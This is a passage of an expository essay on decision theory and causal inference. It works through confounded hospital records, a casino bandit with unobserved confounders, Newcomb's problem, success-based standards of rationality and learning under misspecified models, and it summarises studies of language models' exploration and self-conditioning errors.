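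Graph surgery requires the causal arrows as an input. Shaffer (2009), in *Decision Theory, Intelligent Planning and Counterfactuals*, makes a similar complaint about Savage's best-known example, in which a cook decides whether to break a sixth egg into a bowl of five good ones. Savage's table lists an omelette as the result if the egg is fresh. Shaffer objects that Savage assumes the cook knows what breaking an egg causes. A cook who knew no causal laws would have no reason to expect an omelette rather than eggs that turn to gold or fly away.

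Shaffer also objects to causal decision theory. It requires a probability for statements such as "if I broke the egg, an omelette would result", and he argues that no one has a satisfactory account of such probabilities. Causal diagrams partly answer this second objection, since an agent can calculate the results of an intervention from the altered diagram without needing a theory of what "if" sentences mean. They don't answer the first objection, because someone still has to know where the arrows go.

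Causal theory does help an agent that has severity in its diagram but no data on it. It can see that the arrow from severity to the choice of drug makes the 70% an unreliable forecast. Without further assumptions, it can only calculate wide, overlapping ranges for the two drugs, so it knows to look for other data.

Experience may not teach the hospital's agent the diagram. Ambuehl and colleagues cite a proof by Richens and Everitt (2024) that any agent able to generalise well across a family of altered environments must have learned a causal model, at least implicitly. But the hospital's agent has only seen records from one environment, in which the old doctors prescribed, and a model without severity predicts the average results of those prescriptions well.

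### A casino that exploits its customers' habits

A hospital that distrusts its records can run a trial, assigning the drug by coin toss so that severity doesn't influence who gets it. But a trial shows which option is best on average, and an agent can sometimes do better than always choosing that option.

Bareinboim, Forney and Pearl (2015) show this in *Bandits with Unobserved Confounders* with a story about a casino. (In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payout rates, such as slot machines.) The casino has noticed that gamblers' choices depend on whether they are drunk and whether the machines are blinking. It installs machines that sense both conditions and set their payout rates accordingly. The table gives the chance of winning on each machine, with the gambler's natural choice in bold. All four combinations of these conditions are equally likely.

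| | Sober, no blinking | Sober, blinking | Drunk, no blinking | Drunk, blinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 1 | **10%** | 50% | 40% | **20%** |
| Machine 2 | 50% | **10%** | **20%** | 40% |

The law requires a payout rate of at least 30%. Inspectors recruit gamblers from the floor and send each one to a random machine. Machine 1 then pays (10 + 50 + 40 + 20) / 4 = 30%, and so does machine 2, so the casino passes. But gamblers who choose for themselves win only 15% of the time, the average of the bold figures. The two machines pay equally in both the observational and the experimental data, so any learning algorithm that compares their average payouts will do no better than choosing at random.

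But in every column, the better machine is the one the gambler wasn't going to play. A gambler who always goes against her first choice wins 45% of the time. She doesn't need to know that the lights or the drinks matter, because her first choice already reflects them.

Bareinboim and colleagues turn this into a rule. If x is the option the agent is about to choose, it should switch to the option a that maximises

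E(Y_a | X = x)

where Y_a is the payout that option a would give. In words, the agent asks how well each option does for those who intended to choose x. For the intended option, watching people who follow their inclinations gives the answer. To learn about the others, the agent must stop just before acting, write down what it was going to do, and sometimes do something else. This amounts to a separate experiment for each intention.

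They tested the rule with Thompson sampling, a standard method that draws a plausible payout rate for each option from the agent's current beliefs and picks the option with the highest draw. They averaged results over 1,000 simulations of 1,000 plays each and measured regret, which here is how many fewer wins the agent had than a player who could see both hidden variables. The ordinary version fell about 150 wins short, as expected from winning 30% of the time when 45% was possible. A version that recorded the agent's intention fell 11 short. A third version, which also started with the observed payout for following one's intention and gave extra weight to the option that looked better, fell about one short. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) clarifies that this last version still had to learn the payouts for going against its intention from scratch.

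Because the equal payouts in the casino might look contrived, Bareinboim and colleagues added a second set of rates. Players who choose freely win 40% of the time on machine 1 and 15% on machine 2, while those assigned at random win 35% and 37.5%. Machine 1 looks better in the observational data and machine 2 in the experimental data, but the best policy is again to switch to the machine the player wasn't going to choose, which wins 45% of the time. Ordinary Thompson sampling lost about 84 wins here, and the full causal version lost about 5.

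Noticing the intention gives the gambler information she can get nowhere else, whereas in the smoking case, noticing the craving stopped the agent from drawing a false conclusion from her act.

Under this rule, an agent should sometimes follow an intention rather than go against it. In a variation on the hospital example, drug A also causes a lasting tremor, which is as bad as a 15-point loss in the chance of recovery. Each drug is now worth 0.55 per patient if everyone takes it, so a randomised trial that counted the tremor would show them to be equally good. But 80% of the patients for whom a doctor intends A are severe cases. Across all the patients for whom the doctor intends A, A is worth 0.43 and B 0.40. Where the doctor intends B, A is worth 0.67 and B 0.70. An agent that can't see severity should therefore ask which drug the doctor intends and choose that one, which yields 0.565 on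 average. Seeing severity directly would yield 0.575. A hospital that takes its doctors out of the process loses this information unless it starts to record severity.

In a real hospital, someone would sometimes have to overrule the doctor to learn what happens. *Compliance-Aware Bandits* (2016) objects that this is often impossible or unethical, and suggests using data on whether patients take their assigned treatment, which also reveals something about the hidden groups. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the casino rule to sequences of decisions in which each choice affects the next situation.

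### Taking one's own choices as evidence

The gamblers overlook the evidence in their own intentions. An agent can also make the opposite mistake and treat its own actions as evidence when they are not. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) analyses this mistake in sequence models, programs that learn to predict the next item in a series, such as the next word of a text.

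Their smallest example has two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. A model observes an expert who knows where the prize is and always opens the right box. It correctly learns that if the expert opens box 1, the prize is in box 1. The model then has to act in the expert's place without information about where the prize is, so it gives each box a probability of one half and picks box 1 at random. If it treats its own choice like one of the expert's, it now assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. It would have done the same for box 2 if it had picked that box.

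The prize's location influences both the expert's choice and the result, so it is a confounder. Conditioning on the choice gives P(prize | box 1) = 1, while intervening gives P(prize | do(box 1)) = 1/2. When the model itself chooses, 1/2 is correct because the prize's location did not influence its choice. The model should learn from what it finds in the box but not from having opened it.

The error can persist despite a good deal of contrary evidence. In another example, one of five slot machines pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert picks the best machine with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. Suppose the model imitates the expert, plays machine 3 first, and loses. A loss is three times as likely on a bad machine as on the best one, so the probability that machine 3 is best should fall from 20% to about 8%. But a model that treats its own choice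 as the expert's also counts that choice as evidence, because the expert is six times as likely to play machine 3 if it is the best. This outweighs the loss and raises the probability to 33%. Ortega and colleagues ran three games of 20 rounds with each method. The model that conditioned on its own choices mostly played a wrong machine in two of its three games, while the model that treated them as interventions was mostly playing the best machine by the end of all three. Three games are weak evidence, but the calculation above explains why the first model tends to keep playing a wrong machine.

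Suppose the hospital's agent is an imitator of this kind. When the old doctors prescribed B, the patient had a mild case four times out of five. If the agent prescribes B and then reads its own prescription in the patient's notes, it may conclude that the case is probably mild and skip a test that a severe case would need. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) treats this delusion as a case of hidden confounding and discusses it alongside a related problem in driving. A program that learns from human drivers may find that they usually brake when the dashboard brake light is already on, and learn to brake because the light is on.

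For language models, the hidden variable is whatever the human writers of the training text knew or intended. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food chatbot that tells a customer the menu has cheeseburgers, accepts the customer's correction that it has tacos, and then answers cheeseburgers again when the customer asks once more. They attribute this to the model treating its own earlier sentences as evidence about the menu. They expect the effect to be negligible when other observations reveal enough about the hidden variable.

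Their remedy is to train the model with the expert present. The model makes its own choice, the expert reveals what they would have done, and the training penalises the model for giving the expert's choice a low probability. The game then continues from the model's choice, so the model learns that its own choices aren't evidence about the missing variable. Recordings of an expert aren't enough, however many there are, because they don't show what the expert would have done after the model's mistakes. In 2021 Ortega and colleagues considered learning from recordings alone an open problem.

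### What tests of recent language models find

One recent experiment resembles the slot-machine example. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemma2 models the written history of a game with ten options, in which one option appeared up to 100 times. A random process had generated the history, so how often an option appeared was unrelated to how good it was. The smallest model, with 2 billion parameters, still chose the most frequent option 96% of the time. The 27-billion-parameter model did so only 14% of the time, but it tended to settle on the best option it had tried and left about a third of the ten untested. Schmied and colleagues suspect that the copying comes from training models to imitate text.

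They found that further training with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, made the models explore more. But *When Greedy Wins* (2025) reports that models trained this way on similar games settled on an option sooner than before, and ended up choosing the best option either almost always or hardly ever. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) found in *Semantic Bandits* that giving options meaningful names makes language models explore less, which helps when the names fit the rewards and severely harms performance when they don't. A casino that knew which names a model favours could presumably exploit them, as the imaginary casino exploits its blinking lights. But these studies used ordinary bandit problems, so they don't show whether a current model could work out the imaginary casino's trick.

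Language models can also make more mistakes when their own transcripts contain mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) had models look up a number in a list at each turn and add it to a running total. They then rewrote the transcript so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong. The more errors they inserted, the less accurate the model was at turn 100. This happened even to models with over 200 billion parameters, which were nearly perfect when the transcript contained no errors. One explanation, which fits Ortega's analysis fairly well, is that a page full of mistakes in human text suggests a careless author who will make more, so a model trained to continue text should expect another mistake. Sinha and colleagues offer a simpler version, that the models produce the most likely continuation.

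The effect disappeared in versions of Alibaba's Qwen3 models that write out their reasoning before each answer, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to the earlier answers. For models that don't reason this way, deleting the history also helped, but telling them to check their work didn't fully solve the problem. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) still cites the findings that larger models show the effect too and that reasoning removes it. The sums are artificial, but Sinha and colleagues also report the effect in more realistic agent tasks.

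A model can also mistake words in its own reasoning for evidence. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers interrupted a model's reasoning about a move on a grid and inserted one sentence, in the model's own voice, that named its second choice as the correct move. The model switched every time when it had given its first choice a probability below 70%, and it still switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was 95% or above. Comparison with a neutral sentence of similar form indicated that the sentence's content mattered more than the interruption. The model apparently treated the sentence as a conclusion based on reasons, although the researchers had simply inserted it.

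To use the casino rule, an agent must know what it was about to do. According to *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026), language models mostly fail to estimate what they would have decided in other circumstances, although extra training can teach them to predict some of their own behaviour. The paper's solution lets the model query a copy of itself that doesn't see the biasing information. An agent in the casino could instead query a copy given the same input, including the lights, and record the copy's choice as its own intention. A human gambler can't do this, and it would help the agent only if whatever the casino exploits also reaches the copy.

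## Is a decision procedure rational if it gets good results?

Switching the hospital's agent to causal decision theory doesn't help its patients as long as its causal diagram leaves out the severity of their illness. The agent still prescribes the worse drug, even though its beliefs are consistent and many philosophers would approve of its decision theory. This may seem like a reason to judge agents only by how many patients recover, and not by how they reason.

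*Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) discusses several philosophers who wanted to tie rationality more closely to results. David Gauthier proposed in 1986 that a disposition to choose in a certain way is rational if and only if someone who has it can expect to do at least as well as with any other disposition. Edward McClennen wrote in 1990 that rationality should be "a positive capacity, not a liability". Verbeek's *Justifying Rational Choice* splits their view into the claim that a procedure must succeed to be rational and the claim that any procedure that succeeds is rational. Success here is measured by the agent's own goals, whatever they are.

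A single choice can't show whether a decision procedure gets good results. Verbeek imagines someone who cares only about money and can have either $1 for certain or a 10% chance of $100. The gamble is worth $10 on average, so winning or losing it wouldn't show whether taking it was wise. People who defend judging procedures by their results therefore look at expected results, but these depend on the probabilities used to calculate them. The hospital's agent is doing as well as it can by its own expectations, but not by the true recovery rates.

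*Rational choice*, an essay on means and ends, judges rationality from the agent's own point of view. Suppose a diner would pick salad from the combined menus of two restaurants, but goes to the one that doesn't serve it. The essay counts this as irrational because the diner's own choices, not ignorance or bad luck, prevent the result they wanted. An omitted variable is a form of ignorance, so this standard gives no reason to criticise the hospital's agent. Most people who appeal to results want a more demanding standard.

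### Newcomb's problem

The best-known argument from results concerns a puzzle devised by the physicist William Newcomb. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (Schmidtz and Wright, 2008) credits the philosopher Robert Nozick with introducing it to philosophers in 1969.

A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1 million or nothing. You may take only the opaque box or both boxes. Before you arrived, a very reliable predictor guessed what you would do. It put the million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that one, and left the box empty if it expected you to take both. You know all this except what it predicted.

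Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* gives the two original arguments in a few lines. People who take one box tend to leave rich, people who take two tend to leave poor, and it is better to be rich. On the other hand, the opaque box is already full or already empty, and leaving $1,000 behind can't change that. Evidential decision theory recommends one box and causal decision theory recommends both. Gallow, in *Riches and Rationality*, works out the long-run averages for a predictor that is right 90% of the time:

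| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty | Average over many games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $900,000 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $101,000 |

One-boxing has the higher evidential value even if the predictor is right just 51% of the time, because it only has to raise the probability of getting the million by more than 0.001.

One-boxers therefore ask two-boxers why they aren't rich, if they are so clever. David Lewis, a two-boxer, answered in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* that "the riches were reserved for the irrational". When the two-boxers chose, there was no million for them to take. But Lewis didn't think this should persuade a one-boxer. He imagined a predictor who promises the million to anyone whose choice is irrational under evidential decision theory. No predictor could keep such a promise, because announcing a large enough reward for a choice makes it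 the rational one under that theory. So a one-boxer can consistently deny that irrational people could ever expect to get rich this way, and Lewis called the dispute a standoff.

Gallow continues it as a conversation between Erica, who takes one box, and Chloe, who takes both. Chloe says the comparison is unfair because Erica had more money in front of her. If both faced boxes that were full one time in ten, Chloe would average $101,000 and Erica $100,000. Erica answers with another game. The predictor puts $100 behind a white door if it predicts you will choose the black one, and behind the black door if it predicts you will choose white, and it is right 80% of the time. Someone who always chooses black averages $20, while white would have averaged $80 in the same games. By Chloe's test, choosing black is irrational, and by the same reasoning so is choosing white. Chloe still thinks a fair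 test must give both players the same opportunities, but she has to find another way to set one up.

Greene thinks the two sides have different experiments in mind. One experiment varies the act while holding the prediction fixed, so taking both boxes always brings an extra $1,000. The other varies the theory a person follows, starting before the predictor has examined them, and people with a one-boxing theory end up richer. Greene prefers the second because, if we set aside differences in ability, belief and luck, it would be odd for someone's rationality to leave them worse off.

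However, the second experiment doesn't vindicate evidential decision theory. In a variant of the problem, both boxes are transparent. Once you can see whether the million is there, taking both boxes is better according to both causal and evidential decision theory. A good predictor foresees this and leaves the million-dollar box empty for followers of either theory. The people who tend to get rich follow some third theory, under which they leave the $1,000 even when they can see the million.

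### Imposing a theory on a whole population

To compare theories by their results, we need a measure that applies to all of them, such as Sjölander's average utility under an imposed theory. To define it, Sjölander adds to the causal diagram not only the person's model, M, but also D, the decision theory the person follows. The score of a theory d is

E(U(d))

where U(d) is the utility a person would get if someone set their D to d, for instance through education or regulation. People then choose by d and by their own models, but the real world determines what they get. An agent can't raise its score by having a flattering picture of its situation.

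Sjölander also proposes personal decision theory, under which each person should take the act that would be best for them. Under causal decision theory, as Sjölander defines it, each person should instead take the act with the best average effect in the population. Suppose that 60% of people would be better off smoking and 40% would be better off abstaining, and that each person scores 1 for taking their better option and 0 for taking the worse one. If everyone follows causal decision theory with a correct model, they all smoke and the average score is 0.6. If everyone follows personal decision theory with a correct model, each person takes their better option and the average is 1.

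The general results rest on two assumptions:

- Each agent's model is correct about the quantities its theory uses. An evidential agent needs the right average among people who take each act, a causal agent needs the right average effect of imposing each act, and a personal agent needs to know what each act would bring to that agent.
- A theory affects utility only through the acts it recommends. This fails if, for example, following causal theory makes people so introspective that they become unhappy.

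From these Sjölander proves three theorems:

1. Under the first assumption, all evidential agents take the same act as one another, and so do all causal agents.
2. Under both assumptions, causal theory scores at least as high as any theory that makes everyone take the same act. By the first theorem, that includes evidential theory.
3. Under both assumptions, personal theory scores at least as high as any theory whatever.

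The proofs are short. If everyone performs the same act, the population's average utility is the average effect of imposing that act, which is what causal agents maximise. Personal agents do at least as well because each gets the best result available to that person.

The third theorem is less impressive than it sounds. For a personal agent, a correct model gives the exact utility of every option with certainty, and no agent can do better than one that knows this and picks the best option. In the hospital, a program with a correct model would have no omitted variables and would know in advance which patients would recover on which drug. Between 70% and 90% of patients would then recover, depending on how much the groups cured by each drug overlap.

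The second theorem requires only that a causal agent have the correct average for each drug, which a randomised trial would provide without any data on severity. But the hospital's agent takes its averages from the confounded records, so if it follows causal theory, its model is incorrect and the theorem doesn't apply to it. If it follows evidential theory, the figures in the records are correct, since they are the true rates among the patients who received each drug. The theorem then correctly implies that it will do no better than a causal agent with the trial's figures. Sjölander's optimality results don't show that causal or personal theory is best for an agent whose omitted variable has distorted the figures it relies on.

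### Sjölander's condition for Newcomb's problem

Newcomb's problem can break the second assumption. The predictor may pick up signs of which theory someone follows, perhaps from their eye movements, and in that case the theory affects the contents of the opaque box without going through the act. Let x be the small prize and z the large one. Sjölander keeps the assumption of correct models and supposes that the predictor is accurate enough for evidential agents to take one box. The averages are then:

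- Everyone follows causal theory: x + z × (1 − p₁)
- Everyone follows evidential theory: z × (1 − p₂)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the predictor expects two-boxing under each policy. Subtracting the second line from the first gives x − z × (p₁ − p₂), so causal theory scores higher if

p₁ − p₂ < x / z

For prizes of $1,000 and $1 million, the right-hand side is 0.001. Evidential theory therefore has the higher expected payoff if imposing causal theory instead would raise the probability of a two-boxing prediction by more than 0.001.

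Suppose the predictor uses brain scans, and expects two-boxing from 90% of causal agents and 10% of evidential ones. The difference is 0.8, and the averages are the $101,000 and $900,000 in the table above. A second predictor goes by age and education alone. It could be just as accurate today, if people of different ages happen to follow different theories, but its predictions wouldn't change if a government imposed one theory on everyone. The difference is then zero. If this predictor fills half the boxes, causal agents average $501,000 and evidential agents $500,000. The usual description of the problem gives the predictor's accuracy, while by Sjölander's measure the answer depends on how far its predictions respond to a change of theory. (A theory that told people to take both boxes with some probability between 0 and 1 might beat both, depending on how the predictor reacts to it.)

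In another puzzle, by the philosopher Gregory Kavka, a millionaire offers you $1 million if you form a plan today to drink a toxin tomorrow that will make you ill for a day or two. You will have no reason to drink it tomorrow, because the money depends only on forming the plan. Only someone who sticks to plans regardless can sincerely form this one, so that way of making decisions earns $1 million that no single act could earn. Verbeek reports that critics think this only shows it would be beneficial to believe that sticking to plans is rational, not that the belief is true. A Russian under Stalin might also have benefited from believing everything the Communist Party claimed.

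### What the measure says when models are wrong

Sjölander states that the theories cannot be ranked without further assumptions, partly because agents' models may not match reality, or may not match it equally well. The measure still produces a score in such cases, but the score reflects both the theory and the models that people happen to have.

In the hospital, causal and evidential theory both score 0.55 if neither kind of agent knows about severity. Evidential theory can also score higher. In the variation where the missing variable is the patient's blood pressure a week later, the totals are the right guide and B is better. An evidential agent uses the totals and prescribes B. A causal agent that has the blood pressure data, but wrongly assumes blood pressure influenced the choice of drug, will compare the drugs within each blood pressure group, find A better in both, and prescribe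 A. Causal theory then scores 0.58 and evidential theory 0.70. The evidential agents were right only because nothing confounded the records, so their higher score doesn't make evidential theory the better guide to causes.

A theory may also influence which model its followers have. Sjölander's diagram includes an arrow from D to M because a causal agent might think harder about causes. Suppose that hospitals which adopted causal theory began to ask how their records came about, and that 40% of them found the severity data as a result. Causal theory would then score 0.4 × 0.70 + 0.6 × 0.55 = 0.61, against 0.55 for evidential theory, and all of the advantage would come from better models. To use the measure, a policy-maker would have to predict what people would come to believe after learning each theory, which is more a question for psychology than for decision theory.

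### Is winning enough?

Some writers on rationality use "winning" as a slogan for the success standard. Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024) argue in *Winning isn't enough* that it gives very little guidance. They consider four ways of making it precise and find that each either permits too much or depends on assumptions it doesn't supply.

An agent might count as winning if it never follows a plan that it is certain is worse than another. Money-pump arguments use this standard, but this standard allows an agent to start from almost any beliefs, including those of the program that prescribes B.

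Or an agent might win in the long run by trying different options and keeping to those that have done best. This works if the agent can see its results and always try again. The hospital's agent would eventually switch to A this way. But Clifton and DiGiovanni are mainly interested in choices that affect the distant future, where nobody observes the results that matter and some mistakes are permanent.

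On a third reading, an agent should choose whatever has worked well before. This fails badly in the hospital, because B worked well only while doctors were giving it mostly to mild cases. Past success is a good guide only if the causes behind it are still operating. The agent needs a reason to believe that they are, and that reason can't be the past success of its own beliefs, because the same question would arise about that success.

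Finally, some people reject a decision rule because it recommends something that seems obviously wrong. Clifton and DiGiovanni reply that if we judge acts by their consequences, it isn't clear why such a reaction should count against a rule. Their reply also applies to the earlier rule that prescribes whichever drug comes first in the alphabet. That rule cures more of the hospital's patients than the program does, and we don't yet have a reason, beyond our reaction, to call it a silly way to practise medicine.

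Several readers objected in comments that nobody holds the view under attack. One wrote that he knew of nobody, in academic decision theory or outside it, who thinks avoiding dominated plans is enough to tell you what to do, and complained that the essay named no one. The authors conceded that they should have cited sources. They also pointed to the well-known literature on money pumps, and to published comments that dismiss imprecise probabilities for leading to conclusions the writers find absurd. The objection seems fair against the first reading alone. It is weaker as a defence of the success standard in general, because Gauthier and McClennen did hold, on Verbeek's account, that success is both necessary and sufficient.

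Verbeek rejects both halves of that view. One argument, from the philosopher David Velleman, is that choosing a decision procedure for its success already involves using a procedure, which we can't justify by its success without going in a circle. Almost any procedure can also succeed by its own standard. If success means making an effort to cooperate, unconditional cooperation always succeeds. Verbeek is only partly persuaded by the charge of circularity, since a consistent defender of success will say that success was the right test all along. He puts more weight on a comparison with belief. A careful scientist can rationally hold a false belief, and an agent can similarly follow a rational procedure and fail. But an agent can't rationally follow a procedure that it knows will fail, so Verbeek requires a justified belief in success instead of success itself. The hospital's agent believed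 that B would cure more patients, so the question is again whether its records justified that belief.

### Principles that don't depend on results

Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that we also need principles we accept for other reasons. Their examples include treating symmetrical possibilities as equally likely (the principle of indifference), giving more weight to simpler hypotheses and to those that fit the evidence, deferring to people who know more, and refusing to adopt an exact probability when nothing determines one.

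The hospital is a hard test for them:

- Indifference: an agent with no idea how the old doctors chose might think it equally likely that their habits flattered A or flattered B. The two possibilities cancel out, and it prescribes B.
- Simplicity: a model without severity has fewer parts, and it too favours B.
- Fit with the evidence: models with and without severity can reproduce the two totals in the records equally well.
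- Deference: the doctors could see their patients. An agent that asked them which drug they would choose, and prescribed it, would match their old results, which were better than the program's but worse than giving everyone A.
- Imprecision: the agent keeps the wide ranges for both drugs, and they leave the choice open.

Indifference and simplicity support the worse drug here, even though both seem harmless as principles. This doesn't refute Clifton and DiGiovanni, who claim only that we need some principles of this sort, not that the principles will agree with each other. They compare choosing between these principles to choosing between ethical principles, where reflection can help even if there is no independent fact to discover. They prefer to suspend judgement when the principles don't settle a question, and they accept that this may leave them with no idea which acts are best for the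 distant future.

### Which environments should count?

Someone who judges procedures by their results could also reply that we tested the alphabetical rule in too few places. Suppose three hospitals have the same drugs and the same kinds of patients, but different records. In each, the program prescribes whichever drug looks better in the totals.

| How the old doctors prescribed | A in the records | B in the records | Program's choice | New patients who recover |
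|---|---|---|---|---|
| A mostly for severe cases | 58% | 70% | B | 55% |
| By coin toss | 70% | 55% | A | 70% |
| A mostly for mild cases | 82% | 40% | A | 70% |

In the third hospital, as in the first, the program's figures are off by 12 points for A and 15 for B. But in the third, the errors happen to exaggerate A's real advantage instead of hiding it, so the omission does no harm. An observer who saw only the third hospital's recovery rate would give the program undeserved credit.

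The alphabetical rule gets 70% in all three hospitals, but only because someone gave the better drug the earlier name. If we add hospitals where the names are swapped, so that half have each naming, the rule's average falls to 62.5%. The program ignores names, so its results don't change. But it also depends on luck, because the doctors' habits affect whether a hospital's records mislead it, as in the first row. If w is the share of hospitals where this happens, the program averages 70 − 15w per cent, and it beats the alphabetical rule if w is less than a half.

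But someone had to decide to vary the names, and someone has to choose w. Greene gives three conditions for a fair test of an ideal decision theory: agents should have accurate beliefs, they should have unlimited power to think, and no reward or punishment should depend on the name of the theory they follow. If a demon killed everyone who used causal decision theory, that wouldn't count against the theory, just as poisoning every patient who took a flu treatment wouldn't show that the treatment doesn't work. The first condition removes the hospital's problem by giving every agent the right figures. Greene also allows tests for less than ideal agents, with fixed abilities and a time limit. These are closer to bounded optimality, which compares the programs that a given machine could run. Such a test uses a weighted average over a set of decision problems, and the weights can determine the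 result.

Sjölander's policy-maker takes the weights from the actual population. This makes sense for a program that will work in one hospital whose patients we know. A program that many hospitals might buy needs an average over those hospitals, including ones whose records nobody has examined. We could take the weights from the agent's own beliefs, but the program would then pass easily, because it is certain that its records are a fair guide, and the success standard would again test only coherence. To take them from the true frequencies, we have to find out how often records like these mislead, which requires the information about how doctors prescribe that the program lacked.

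## What does an agent come to believe when no model it can represent is true?

The hospital's agent could learn more by treating patients and watching the results. But its model is misspecified, because no single recovery rate for drug B is right for both the old doctors' patients and the agent's. An agent like this can keep learning without reaching the truth, because the truth isn't among the possibilities it considers. Statisticians and economists have worked out what such an agent tends to believe instead.

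### How far a model is from the truth

The usual measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Suppose each result y has a true probability Q(y), and a model with setting θ gives it the probability Q_θ(y). The divergence of the model from the truth is

D(Q ‖ Q_θ) = Σ Q(y) × ln [Q(y) / Q_θ(y)]

The ratio in brackets is a result's true probability divided by its probability under the model. The divergence is the average of the logarithm of this ratio, with each result weighted by its true probability. It is zero if the model matches the truth exactly, and positive otherwise.

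If B cures 55% of patients and the model's figure is 70%, the divergence is 0.55 × ln(0.55/0.70) + 0.45 × ln(0.45/0.30), or about 0.05 per patient. Over 100 patients this adds up to about 5, so the results are typically around 150 times more probable under the true rate than under the model's.

Formally, a model is misspecified if even its best setting has a divergence above zero:

min over θ of Σ w(a) × D(Q(· | a) ‖ Q_θ(· | a)) > 0

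Here w gives some weight to every act a. Since a divergence can't be negative, the condition means that no single setting is right about all the acts. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) defines the opposite case, a correctly specified agent, as one for which some setting gives the true probabilities of the results for every act and every signal the agent might observe before acting.

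Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, showed that when no setting of a model's parameters is right, a Bayesian's beliefs end up, under certain conditions, confined to a particular set of settings as data accumulate. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a related result for very flexible models, where beliefs gather around the settings with the smallest divergence from the truth.

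Suppose an agent is sure that B cures either 60% or 70% of patients and thinks both equally likely. The true rate is 55%, so the divergence is about 0.005 for 60% and 0.05 for 70%. After 200 patients, an agent that follows Bayes's rule will typically be almost certain that the rate is 60%, with odds of thousands to one, even though that is false.

Beliefs may also never settle, as Berk showed with an example. Suppose a drug cures exactly half of patients, but the agent giving it considers only cure rates of 40% and 60%. The two rates fit equally well. Each recovery multiplies the odds on 60% by 1.5 and each failure divides them by 1.5, so the odds drift up and down at random. The agent will keep switching between being nearly certain of 60% and nearly certain of 40%, no matter how many patients it treats. If it had also considered 50%, its beliefs would have converged on that rate.

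### When the agent's own acts produce the data

In these results the data keep coming in the same way whatever the agent believes. But an agent that acts on its beliefs also influences what it will see next. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, combine Berk's idea with the economist's notion of equilibrium to describe where such an agent can come to rest. For a single agent, the process is a loop:

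1. The agent takes each act a with some frequency π(a).
2. The real world determines the results.
3. The agent adopts the setting that best fits those results, which is the θ that minimises Σ π(a) × D(Q(· | a) ‖ Q_θ(· | a)).
4. It works out which acts are best according to that setting.

The agent is in a Berk-Nash equilibrium if the acts it picks in step 4 are the ones it was already taking in step 1. The sum in step 3 is the same as the one in the definition of misspecification, except that it weights each act by how often the agent takes it, so acts the agent never takes have no effect on the sum.

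*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* gives the example of a monopolist who assumes that a relation is a straight line when it may be curved. If the relation is between price and sales, the line that fits best around low prices will differ from the one that fits best around high prices. The line the monopolist learns therefore depends on the prices it has been charging, and may make those prices look right.

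The theory also covers agents whose models are correct, with Nash equilibrium and self-confirming equilibrium as special cases. In a self-confirming equilibrium, an agent is right about the consequences of the actions it takes but may be wrong about the consequences of actions it never tries. It can stay wrong because it never tries them, even if its model could represent what would happen.

### Correct data and a wrong diagram

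The economist Ran Spiegler studied agents who have accurate data but interpret them with the wrong causal diagram. As Ambuehl and colleagues explain, such an agent estimates how each variable depends on its direct causes in the diagram, and then multiplies these estimates together. For a chain X → Y → Z, the formula is

P(X, Y, Z) = P(X) × P(Y | X) × P(Z | Y)

The product can be wrong even when every factor on the right is accurate, because Z might depend on X in ways the diagram leaves out. *Behavioral Causal Inference* (2023) models people who have data on different sets of variables, where each person's diagram includes only the variables in their data. It also notes that Spiegler's framework is a case of Berk-Nash equilibrium.

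Spiegler's best-known example is the Dieter's Dilemma. A woman takes a supplement that hides a harmless symptom of a disease but doesn't affect the disease. She thinks the symptom causes the disease, so her diagram is supplement → symptom → disease, but in fact the supplement and the disease both affect the symptom.

Suppose she has the disease on half of all days and takes the supplement on half of all days, at random, and the supplement always hides the symptom. Four kinds of day are then equally common:

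| | Disease | No disease |
|---|---|---|
| Supplement | No symptom | No symptom |
| No supplement | Symptom | No symptom |

She has the disease on every day with the symptom and on a third of the days without it. According to her diagram, taking the supplement guarantees a symptom-free day, which gives a risk of 1/3. Without the supplement, she has the symptom half the time, which gives a risk of 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 2/3. She concludes that the supplement halves her risk, although the table shows the disease on half of the days she takes it and half of the days she doesn't.

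If the drawbacks of taking the supplement are as bad for her as a one-third chance of the disease, she will be indifferent between taking it and not, and can go on taking it every other day, which in turn sustains her false belief. If she took it more often, she would have more days with the disease but without the symptom, and the supplement would seem less useful. If she took it less often, it would seem more useful.

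Her beliefs about averages won't reveal that her model is wrong either. She puts the probability of disease at 1/3 on half of the days and 2/3 on the other half, which averages to the correct frequency of 1/2. Ambuehl and colleagues report Spiegler's general result that an agent gets the overall frequency of every variable right if its diagram has a direct link between every two causes of the same variable.

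Spiegler also identified conditions under which such an agent will correctly predict the results of its acts despite a wrong diagram. The agent must act before observing anything, and the act and all the results it cares about must form what he calls an ancestral clique. In an ancestral clique, every variable is directly linked to every other, and no variable outside the group is shown as a cause of any variable in it. The agent's own diagram need not have this property if another diagram that implies the same pattern of statistical independence does. The dieter's diagram fails because it has no direct link between supplement and disease. If she left out the symptom and drew a single arrow from supplement to disease, she would find that the supplement has no effect on the disease.

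The hospital agent's diagram, drug → recovery, meets the condition. But the condition ensures only that the diagram doesn't distort the data, and the old records are confounded. Results from patients the agent treats itself aren't confounded, because it never sees how ill they are.

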